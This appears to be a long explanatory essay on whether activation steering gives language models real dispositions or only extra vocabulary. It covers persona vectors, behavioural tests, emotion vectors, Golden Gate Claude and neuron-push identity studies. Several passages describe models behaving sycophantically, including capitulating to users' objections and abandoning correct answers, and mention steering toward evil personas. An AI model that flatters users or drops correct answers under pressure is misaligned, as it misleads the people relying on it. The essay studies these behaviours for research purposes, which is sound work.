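# Does activation steering give a language model a disposition or only insert vocabulary?

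## What is activation steering, and what would count as a disposition?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights, the parameters set by training, stay the same. Adding the right vector to the activations can make a chatbot bring up weddings, flatter the user or recommend cruelty when it would otherwise have given ordinary advice. Researchers use the technique to learn how models represent concepts and to control traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy.

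Steering often visibly changes a model's text within a sentence or two, but it is much harder to tell what else has changed. The model may have gained something like a character trait that also shapes its decisions, its reasoning and how it describes itself, or certain words may only have become more likely. Anyone who hopes to make a model cautious by adding a "caution" vector needs to know which has happened, because a model that talks about care and then takes the reckless option is arguably worse than one that never mentions care.

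### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running totals, one vector per token, are called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, each vector in the residual stream has 1,600 entries.

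The stream also carries messages between layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found early layers writing features into small regions of the stream from which later layers read them. So a vector that somebody adds halfway up becomes part of what all the later layers work on. The whole intervention fits on one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the vector's strength. A negative α steers the model away from the concept, and α = 0 leaves the model unsteered. The later layers process the altered stream as usual and turn it into word probabilities.

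Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because a coefficient of 2 can change activations slightly in one experiment and greatly in another. Some teams multiply the raw vector by the coefficient. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, rescale the vector so that the coefficient is a fraction of the stream's average length. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measure the coefficient relative to how much activations normally vary along the vector.

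### Where the vector comes from

The simplest form of activation steering uses two words. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love". When they added the difference to the model's activations on the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

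Two prompts can differ in many incidental ways, such as the length and spelling of the words that distinguish them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore used hundreds of pairs instead of one. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that did not. They recorded the activations at that letter and averaged the differences across pairs. They then tested every layer and found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They also capped the coefficient because stronger steering degraded the writing.

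Persona vectors extend the recipe to character. A persona vector is a steering vector for a trait, usually the mean activation over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses that do not:

v = mean(h, trait shown) − mean(h, trait absent)

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced the term, and later papers repeat the procedure with small changes. Researchers get the two sets of responses by giving the model opposite instructions. For example, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) pairs "Respond like a strategic planner" with an instruction not to plan or outline.

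The altruism vector in Sun and Zhang's *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) illustrates the full procedure. They first described the trait as benefiting others, often at some sacrifice to oneself, while expecting nothing in return. A language model used this description to write 50 moral dilemmas about charity, coworkers and volunteering. Sun and Zhang combined each dilemma with five prefixes that asked for an altruistic answer and five that asked for the opposite, which made 500 prompts. Another language model, acting as a judge, scored each response from 0 to 100 for altruism. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. They then ran the remaining responses through Qwen 2.5-7B, the model under study, averaged the residual stream across each response's tokens, and took the difference between the altruistic and opposing averages.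 They applied the vector at layer 20 of 28, where its effects were stable, and mostly used coefficients between −3 and 3 because the text became incoherent outside that range.

The two averages nearly always differ, so the subtraction yields a vector whether or not the model represents the trait as a direction. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a vector that marks when a model is about to give in to a user's objection. Their first vector scored 0.81 at separating giving in from holding firm on the 52 cases used to build it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It scored only 0.53 on questions that weren't used to build it. A serious experiment therefore tests a vector on new material and includes a random-direction control, which uses a random vector of the same size to show how much change any push would cause.

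*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear exactly why steering methods succeed, although most of the field assumes that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

Activation steering can be compared with three other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Feature clamping uses a tool that breaks activations into thousands of learned components, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a landmark. The researcher fixes one component at a chosen value whatever the input, whereas ordinary steering adds to the existing activations. Prompting adds an instruction to the text, such as "you are a generous assistant", and affects the model's internal state only as the model processes those words. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, often with LoRA, which takes less compute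 because it trains only a small low-rank change to them. Developers call this character training when the aim is a chosen set of traits and values. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) does this by writing roughly ten first-person statements of character, training the model to prefer responses that fit them, and then training it further on its own written reflections about who it is.

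### Two hypotheses, and some cases in between

One hypothesis is that steering only causes lexical insertion, meaning that the model uses words tied to a concept more often without a matching change in its decisions or reasoning. The other is that steering produces a disposition, a tendency to act, reason and describe oneself in a certain way across many situations, including ones that don't mention the trait.

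Steering may only insert vocabulary, and some researchers intend it to. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds vectors solely to make a model write one word in place of another. A vector can also turn out narrower than its makers intended. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector had carried the idea of something expected, its effect would have moved to whichever letter now had that meaning. Under all five reassignments, the effect stayed mainly with the old letters. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the average effect on their scale was 3.00 measured by the old lettering and −0.33 measured by meaning. On a different dataset, of moral judgements, the effect followed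 the meaning instead. The same method can evidently produce either kind of vector, and a good score on the original lettering would not have distinguished between them.

Some cases fall between inserting vocabulary and giving a disposition, and people don't usually distinguish them when they talk about "traits". One is making a topic salient. Turner and colleagues built a vector from the word "weddings", and at the best layer more than 90 per cent of completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2 per cent without it. The steered model also became better at predicting whole sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting unrelated ones, so the vector did more than insert vocabulary. But nothing in these results suggests that the model had come to value marriage or would choose anything differently, and a count of nine wedding words could not have detected such a change.

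A role is harder to classify. A model can play an altruist, and while it does, its choices may fit the part. Maiya and colleagues compare this to an actor, who may behave differently offstage. Anthropic uses the same comparison in its work on what it calls the Assistant Axis. In that account, the ordinary helpful Assistant is one character in a "persona space" within the activations, and strange behaviour may mean that another character has replaced it. If this picture is right, a role differs from a disposition in degree. A role that the model plays in every context, and that no instruction can make it drop, has most of what people mean by character.

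### What philosophers mean by a disposition

Papers on steering use the word "disposition" loosely. Moskvoretskii and colleagues treat a persona as a "behavioral disposition" but say they do not try to settle what a persona is. Philosophers have studied dispositions for longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a glass that tends to shatter when struck. Being struck is the stimulus and shattering is the manifestation. On the simplest analysis, an object has this disposition exactly when it would shatter if struck.

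Three kinds of counterexample trouble that analysis, and each has a counterpart in steering. Packing material can mask a glass's fragility, because the wrapped glass survives being struck even though it is as fragile as before. Similarly, a steered model might have a trait that doesn't show because safety training blocks it, or because the steering is so strong that it garbles the text. A styrofoam dish can mimic fragility if someone nearby who hates styrofoam tears it apart on hearing it struck. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar case in one family of vectors, built from task instructions such as an order to flip as many cards as possible. These vectors made models gamble more in card and balloon games. When the researchers removed surface cues from the vectors, chiefly those for choosing larger quantities, about two-thirds of the effect disappeared, so much of the apparent appetite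 for risk was a push towards larger numbers.

In the third case, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device, an "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever something is about to touch it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a wire is live. Steering is closely similar, since the trait appears only while outside machinery supplies the vector. One can say that the weights alone lack the disposition, or that the weights and vector together have it. The second description fits the experiments better because they test the combined system.

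Most everyday dispositions also show themselves in many ways. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, points out that an irascible person may get angry on being yelled at, on being politely told to wait, or on being disagreed with, and that no single "if this, then that" captures the trait. Dispositions also come in degrees, as a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler. Owens (2014) defends the view that having a character trait just is having dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways in certain circumstances. If that is even roughly correct, establishing that steering has given a model a trait takes several kinds of evidence. A single experiment is not enough, because the model might have the disposition but fail the test because something masks it, or pass because something else mimics it.

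### Why reading the text is not enough

Most steering experiments rely on one kind of evidence, the score an LLM judge gives to a steered response. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sorted 53 traits this way, counting a trait as steerable if its unsteered score was below 70 out of 100 and steering raised it by at least ten points. The method is inexpensive and scales well, but the judge scores only the words, which lexical insertion can supply. A reply full of "kindness" and "making a difference" reads as altruistic whether or not the model gives any money away.

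Other work has also found that LLM judges are swayed by surface features. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as systematically different scores for two inputs that differ only in features irrelevant to their meaning. In tests on computer code, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that judges give too much credit for clear names and tidy comments and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. One judge gave a codebase four out of five, while a human expert gave it two. Code is very different from character, but there is a similar gap between how something reads and what it does.

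Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between their judge and human readers, and Zeng and colleagues got similar curves from two different judges. This is good evidence that the steered text sounds evil or sycophantic, but it doesn't show whether the model would act that way. The usual set-up is also somewhat circular, as Sun and Zhang acknowledge, because the model that rated the steered responses had earlier picked the examples from which they built the vector.

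Word counts are even less reliable. Aamir and Bin Adil describe a model that gives up a correct answer by writing "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which a program searching for "Mars" marks as correct. When they had a judge identify the model's final answer, the measured rate of giving in rose by about 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. So the problem is less the use of a language model as a judge than the question it is asked. Asking which answer the model settled on gives a behavioural measure, meaning a score based on what the model does, while asking how altruistic a response sounds does not.

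### Five tests

Five tests go further than a rating of tone, and the altruism vector can show how each would work.

The *unnamed-trait test* looks for effects in situations that never mention the trait. Suppose a user asks the steered model to plan a week of shifts for a small team, and one of the shifts is unpleasant. A model with an altruistic disposition might spread the burden fairly or suggest that the user take the unpleasant shift. Under lexical insertion, the plan would be the usual one with some warm words about caring added, and the same words would appear where they are irrelevant, such as in a packing list. The task should differ from the dilemmas used to build the vector, or the test only measures how well the vector reproduces its source. Maiya and colleagues use a related method. They tell a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge infers the choice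 from the model's replies to unrelated requests. The prompt names both traits, but the model never has to describe itself.

The *decision test* measures what the model chooses. The dictator game suits altruism well because the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Sun and Zhang found that steering raised the gift, though ratings and choices did not always change together in their games. The effect must also be larger than that of the random-direction control. Kocielnik and colleagues use eight random vectors per model and count an effect only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random one, in the intended direction. It also helps to include a game in which generosity means a smaller number, such as the overfishing game, where two players harvest from a shared lake and the stock collapses if they take too much. A vector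 that merely makes the model choose larger numbers would raise the harvest in this game as well as the gift in the dictator game.

The *agreement test* compares a model's behaviour with its self-report, which is what it says about its own traits in a questionnaire or when asked directly. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that people who use questionnaires to predict a model's behaviour assume that one disposition underlies both what it says and what it does. To test this assumption, they apply the same vector at the same strength but measure self-report and behaviour in separate sessions, so that answering the questionnaire cannot influence the decision. A model fails if it calls itself selfless but keeps $90, or if it calls itself self-interested but gives away half its money. Passing is limited evidence of a shared trait, because the same researchers blended two nearly perpendicular vectors,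 one that changed self-report and one that changed behaviour, and could usually make both change together without any such trait.

In the *counter-pressure test*, someone tries to talk the model out of the trait. Maiya and colleagues append instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, in eight versions across 500 prompts, and check whether a trained classifier can still recognise the persona. A model with an altruistic disposition may soften its tone but should keep giving money, while one that only sounds altruistic should revert to the ordinary assistant. The amount the model gives matters more than its wording, especially in this test, because the vector acts again on the activations for each new token and may keep the vocabulary in place whatever the user says.

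Unsteered models also need to be challenged in the same way for comparison, because they yield easily. When Aamir and Bin Adil challenged two small models that had answered correctly, the models switched to wrong answers in 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of cases. A bare "Are you sure?" worked best on one model and an emotional appeal worked best on the other, so a test that uses only one style of pressure proves little.

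The *persistence test* measures how long the trait lasts. With the vector still on, the altruistic model might play the dictator game, spend twenty turns on a spreadsheet and then play again. In a harder version, Maiya and colleagues let an unmodified model write the first reply, then hand the conversation to the altered model with the request "Tell me more", to see whether the persona returns after text that lacks it. One can also switch the vector off halfway through the conversation. Steering doesn't change the weights, so any generosity that remains must come from the earlier text, which includes the model's own gifts. A fine-tuned model has no vector to switch off, because its training has changed the weights.

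## How can adding a vector change more than the next word?

A steering vector enters the residual stream partway through the model and can affect the output by two routes. It can travel unchanged to the end and make particular words more likely, which is the direct route. It also changes the input to later layers, which can then compute something different, and this is the indirect route. The direct route is enough to explain steering that only inserts vocabulary, but a change in how the model interprets a situation or reaches a decision would normally need the indirect route.

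### The direct route

A vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 stays in the running total to the last layer unless some later layer happens to cancel it. The model then multiplies the stream by its output matrix, which contains one row of numbers, u_t, for every token t in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. If the vector arrives unchanged, the score of token t rises by roughly

α(u_t · v)

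The product u_t · v is large when the token's row and the steering vector point in similar directions, and negative when they point in opposite ones.

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, and steering raises its score by 4 without changing the other scores. This multiplies the word's weight by e⁴, or about 54.6, from 0.001 to 0.0546, while the other words' combined weight stays at 0.999. The new probability is 0.0546 / (0.999 + 0.0546), or about 5 per cent. Doubling the steering coefficient raises the score by 8 and the probability to about 75 per cent, so the text is mostly that word. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same exponential pattern in a simplified model, where steering multiplies a token's weight by a larger factor the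 more strongly the model associates the token with the positive examples.

The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before the output matrix. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out that adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. In seven models, simple classifiers recognised sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about equally well with or without the length, and those that saw only the length did little better than guessing. Length mattered more for fluency under strong steering. So leaving out normalisation probably causes little error about which words a vector favours, but the formula can't predict when the text will stop being fluent.

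### The indirect route

The later layers read the altered stream through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs, small networks that process each token's vector separately. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control refusal. They recovered 85 per cent of the effect from about a tenth of the connections between these components, and lost only 8.83 per cent of performance when they stopped the vectors from changing which tokens the heads attended to.

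Some of the best evidence for the indirect route comes from tasks in which the right word depends on the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors for 12 such tasks, including forming plurals and naming antonyms, by subtracting activations on prompts with incorrect examples from activations on prompts with correct ones. Nadaf then added each vector to the activations on prompts without examples. Across six models, at the best layer and strength, the plural vectors produced the right answer in 85 to 100 per cent of cases and the past-tense vectors in 82 to 98 per cent. Favouring a fixed list of words could not produce these results, because the model has to write "dogs" after "dog" and "cities" after "city".

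When Nadaf projected the vectors through the output matrix, the highest-scoring tokens did not form a sensible list, even for vectors that were more than 90 per cent accurate. Steering also worked best when the models could already do some of the task without help. The vectors therefore seem to select a computation that the weights already support. If trait vectors work similarly, steering can make a model act altruistically only if the model has learned how altruists behave.

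The results differ when the target is one particular word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the output matrix to find layers where a concept is already readable, and recommends steering there. In two small models, adding a vector at the recommended layer changed the answer from "London" to "Paris", but adding it at the middle layer had no effect.

### A bias on words alone

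The ideal test of the lexical hypothesis would keep the vector's direct effect on token scores and remove its indirect effect through later layers. Researchers could measure how much a steering vector raises each token's score on average, then add the same amounts to an unsteered model's scores at every step. This bias would affect the model's internal processing only through the words it had already put into the text. If it raised gifts in the dictator game as much as the altruism vector does, vocabulary would be enough to explain the generosity. Any larger increase from the vector would have to come from the later layers. A random-direction control can't answer this question, because a random vector doesn't favor the relevant words.

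*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can score highly for style without changing a model's internal activations. The researchers counted which words were typical of, say, advanced or polite writing, and raised the scores of those words whenever they were already plausible next words. An LLM judge placed 84.5 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's texts at the intended reading level, compared with 37.1 per cent when the researchers only prompted the model. For politeness, the figures were 77.2 and 56.7 per cent. Prompting was a weak baseline, since these models had no training in following instructions, and the experiment didn't include activation steering.

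The study closest to the missing comparison used math problems. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors one layer at a time by rewarding correct answers. A vector at the last layer can only change word scores, because no later layer can process it. This vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only a modest part of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

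The Qwen vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the end of the prompt instead of using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Presumably an answer that starts with "To" tends to continue by setting out a method. Each word the model generates becomes part of its input, so one inserted word can change the reasoning that follows, and a better score on a behavioural measure doesn't rule out a lexical cause.

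Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector. When they sent the earlier vector straight to the output matrix, it had roughly the same effect as the last-layer vector. Most of the additional gain in Qwen came from the final layer's MLP, so the same vector acted both directly on the output and through the final layer.

Neither team studied personas. In a persona experiment, it would help to have the model give its decision, such as the number of dollars to give away, as its first token. A word bias could then affect the decision only by raising the score of the number itself.

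### Emotion vectors

Anthropic's emotion vectors show why a list of favoured words is hard to interpret. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

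When the "desperate" vector is projected onto the output matrix, it raises the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" and lowers those of "pleased" and "enjoyed". The "sad" vector raises the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The direct effect of adding one of these vectors would therefore be just what the lexical hypothesis predicts.

The same vectors also respond when the situation changes but the emotional words don't. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening. Early layers showed no clear difference at the changed digit. In later layers, activation along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap was pronounced just before the model began its reply. A vector that represented only frightened vocabulary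 should not respond to an 8 in place of a 1, because the difference depends on combining the number with information about the drug.

This test measures the vector's activity without steering, so it shows what normally activates the direction but not what happens when someone adds it. One might expect the later layers to treat an added "terrified" vector much as they treat a real sign of danger, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that steering with emotion vectors changes the model's choices. They also found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current phrase rather than a lasting mood for any one character. Steering at every token therefore sustains a signal that would normally come and go.

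Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), goes further by starting with vectors that are each defined by a token. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This method corrects for the difference between how early layers and the last layer encode information. That difference is also a reason not to read too much into Nadaf's meaningless word lists.

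These directions carried unspoken steps of reasoning. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, "halfway" and "done" appeared among them, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the whole set, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So a vector closely tied to a word may also contribute to the model's unspoken reasoning.

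The forum post *an exploration of the j lens* informally describes a direction in Gemma-4-31B that favoured British spellings on one side and corporate language on the other. Steering towards the British side made a history of an English village turn to a manor and the lords of a castle, while steering the other way made it turn to new homes and businesses. Steering also changed the character of the speakers in an invented chat. The post is unfinished and shows only a few selected samples, but a bias on spelling alone would not obviously have changed the history's subject matter.

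### Vectors built to produce one word

A vector built to produce a single word should be the most likely to stay on the direct route. *AutoLexSteer* makes such vectors by having the model guess words from clues. To replace "treasury" with "bank", it took the model's activations on clues that pointed to "bank", such as money, finance, teller and account, and subtracted the activations on clues that pointed to "treasury", such as money, finance, bonds and reserve. Neither answer appeared among the clues.

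They then measured how far the effect spread in Llama-3.1-8B, using an LLM judge to score each shift towards the target from 0 to 2. Across 15 target words, the average score was 1.28 in sentences that already suggested the target, 0.66 in sentences that suggested the word it was meant to replace, and 0.18 in unrelated sentences. Combining vectors from five source words also had some effect on related words that the researchers had held back; the score was 0.59, compared with 0.23 in unrelated sentences.

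*AutoLexSteer* takes this selectivity as a sign that the vector captures a meaning. But a constant bias on one word would also look selective. Suppose "bank" has a 10 per cent chance of ending a sentence about public reserves and a 0.001 per cent chance of ending one about a vaccine appointment. Adding 4 to its score in both places raises the first probability to about 86 per cent but the second to only 0.05 per cent. The spread to related contexts could therefore come from the model's probabilities before steering.

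The researchers tried a partly lexical control, which used the difference between the model's input vectors for the two words. It scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 in the three kinds of sentence and damaged fluency much more than the clue-based vector did. Given a sentence about the government moving public reserves, the control produced "bank of the river", whereas the clue-based vector produced "bank for safekeeping". The control evidently added the word without the right sense. However, the researchers added both vectors at the same middle layer, where the model no longer encodes words as it does at the input, so the control's failure doesn't show that a bias on the output would fail too.

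The same guessing game can be used to steer behaviour. The researchers built a vector from clues for "honest" on one side and for "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" on the other, without showing the model any examples of honest conduct. The judge's honesty score rose from 0.39 to 1.54 on prompts where users made leading claims, but only from 0.12 to 0.30 on prompts where agreeing was appropriate. These results are preliminary and again rest on a judge, but the judge checked whether the model corrected the user's claim, which takes more than honest-sounding vocabulary. Word associations were apparently enough to build a vector that changed what the model asserted.

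### Three attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that produce a persona. They studied six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate ones, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each model, the persona vector's direction changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. Most of that layer's contribution came from the same three heads for every persona. The researchers named these style modulation heads.

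Steering these heads alone raised the judge's trait scores, usually with less damage to the text than steering the whole residual stream. The researchers also prompted Qwen2.5-7B to adopt a persona and then set the output of the important heads to zero, starting with those three. Trait scores fell sharply, while scores for coherence and general knowledge stayed steady. Removing random heads did not cause a similar drop. Prompted personas therefore depend on the same components that carry the steering effect, so the vector is less likely to be merely promoting certain words at the output.

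It is less clear that those heads hold anything like character. If the same three heads serve both an evil persona and a humorous one, they may carry style in general, with the particular trait determined elsewhere. The model keeps its knowledge without them, which fits this reading. Izawa and colleagues describe the heads as changing style with little effect on facts, but they add that harmful personas overlapped with the circuits for reasoning and following instructions and were more than a matter of style. All the trait scores came from an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads affect decisions. In two larger models, heads of this kind appeared in several layers, so the simpler pattern may hold only for small models.

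In Qwen2.5-7B, the sharp change happens at layer 20, where Sun and Zhang added their altruism vector. The persona's direction hardly changes after that layer, so much of the vector may have taken the direct route and reached the output unchanged. The remaining layers could still have acted on it, and only a comparison with a word bias would show how much each route contributed to the larger gifts.

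### One vector, four tasks

For convenience, we have so far talked about an altruism vector or a "desperate" vector as though the vector were the concept. The common assumption that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. People who hold it usually also assume that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that the sum of two vectors means both concepts together.

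Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample to each in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a note published in November. Hewitt used gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and not towards the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

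The direct route can hardly account for this. In the formula α(u_t · v), a larger α pushes harder on the same words in the same proportions. For one vector to have four different effects, the later layers must respond to it differently at different strengths. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* raises a related doubt about ordinary steering vectors. Across 950 concepts in a small Gemma model, breaking a steering vector into learned components turned up the component for the intended concept at most 0.4 per cent of the time. That could also be a fault in the components, which only approximate how the model works.

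Hewitt's experiments show that such strange vectors exist, but not that subtracting two averages is likely to produce one by accident. One objection is that nobody would come across these vectors without searching for them, and that a difference between averages is more natural. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples. This reply seems fair, but Hewitt also allows that some directions may really be linear, and adding vectors often works in practice, as it did for the blended vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues.

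A vector is an input to the layers above it, so its meaning depends on what those layers do with it at a given strength, alongside everything else in the residual stream. That makes it hard to equate a vector with a concept. An altruism vector that makes a model generous at a coefficient of 1 may do something else at 3, and adding a caution vector won't necessarily make the model both generous and cautious. Researchers therefore have to test each strength and combination separately.

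## What does it show when a steered model says it is a bridge?

In May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic then offered to the public, said it was the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers steered it by feature clamping. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had broken the model's middle-layer activations into millions of learned features. One feature became active in response to pictures of the bridge and to text about it in English, Japanese, Greek and several other languages. The researchers clamped this feature to ten times its maximum value.

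When asked "what is your physical form?", the model usually answered that it had none because it was an AI model. Anthropic reported that, with its Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and added that its physical form was the bridge itself. The bridge is the best-known example, but Templeton and colleagues also clamped features that changed how the model read computer code.

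Two days after publishing the study, Anthropic put "Golden Gate Claude" online for 24 hours, and the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. According to Anthropic, it suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison reports in the blog post *Golden Gate Claude* that the model's first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included pouring the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination", which would remain open to pedestrians.

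Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it further. So the model wasn't following an instruction to play a part, but there are still at least two explanations for what it said.

### Two readings of "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

A model's self-model, if it has one, is whatever internal information it uses to answer questions about itself, such as who made it and whether it has a body. On the *self-model reading*, the clamp altered that information so that the bridge replaced the AI. On the *topic reading*, the clamp made the bridge so prominent that it appeared wherever it could fit in a sentence, including after "I am". *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes an identity that a model represents from one that occupies the first-person role. The clamped model was certainly representing the bridge, but it is much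 less clear that the bridge occupied the first-person role.

The rest of the reply adds little evidence, because the natural continuation of "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is more first-person talk about being a bridge.

The demo's other answers favour the topic reading. The bridge also supplied the pelican's name and took over the answer about pretzels, which doesn't suggest that the model's beliefs about what a pretzel is had changed. The famous question also invites a physical object as an answer, because it asks about "physical form". In a transcript that riceissa posted as *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), the user twice asked the broader question "who are you?" Both times the model said that it was Claude, an AI with no physical form, and then talked about the bridge or the landmarks of San Francisco. It denied being obsessed with the bridge or having mentioned it, although it had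 opened the conversation by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is only one conversation, and Anthropic's announcement of the demo doesn't give the strength of the clamp. A stronger clamp might also have changed the answer to "who are you?" Still, the model called itself Claude and kept returning to the subject of bridges, as we would expect if the topic reading is right.

Asking the clamped model about somebody else would give better evidence. If it says that the user is a bridge too, steering is inserting the topic wherever it fits. If it describes others normally and only its own identity changes, the self-model reading is much better supported. It would also help to ask questions about the model that "the bridge" can't answer, such as "Were you trained on text?" A model that represents itself as a bridge should say no, while a model in which steering has only made the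 topic more prominent should say yes and perhaps still mention the bridge.

A third kind of evidence is whether a model's identity affects its other responses. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models told which model they were associated their own name, more than a competitor's, with "Me" and with "Good". This shows more than completing "I am" does, but the test would be hard to adapt to the bridge because the clamp would presumably favour bridges in any pairing. Anthropic's two announcements describe striking replies but don't include comparisons of these kinds.

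### Pushing every neuron in a model

A steered model's claim to be a bridge is less remarkable if almost any disturbance can change its stated identity. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an October 2026 project from the Neuron Persona Library, comes close to measuring how easily that happens. Each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B's MLPs adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, more strongly when the neuron is more active. The project tested how the model answered "Who are you?" with one neuron's direction added or subtracted at a time. This is ordinary activation steering, except that nobody chose the vectors for their meaning.

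Without a push, the model replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9 per cent), it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed upwards, for example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off-topic.

These pushes were very large. The project started with an added vector 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, which outweighed everything the model had computed up to that point. If the reply was incoherent, the project tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times the typical length, and kept the coherent reply produced by the strongest steering. Gentler steering would probably have produced fewer new identities. Perhaps more surprisingly, the model kept some version of its usual identity, or at least didn't adopt a new one, in more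 than 96 per cent of cases.

The labels are also uncertain. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned them, and no human has checked them. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when the computer processes them in different batches, although 536 of 580 clear personas came back when the project reran them. The most serious limit for this question is that the project used only one prompt. It did not ask the pushed model who Marie Curie was, so it is unknown whether the model would have called her a smallpox virus too.

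Even so, the figures show that a vector unrelated to the self can change what a model says it is. Someone who tries enough vectors will find thousands that do this. A researcher who reports one impressive "I am" should therefore say how many vectors and strengths they tried before finding it.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents being the usual Assistant, instead of steering the model toward a topic. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

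They first drew up 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. For each role, they wrote five system prompts, which are instructions that set up a conversation before the user speaks. They paired each prompt with 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", to get 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge sorted the responses by whether the model had fully taken on the role, taken it on while still calling itself an AI, or not taken it on. For each role with enough usable responses, they averaged the residual stream at the middle layer to get a role vector.

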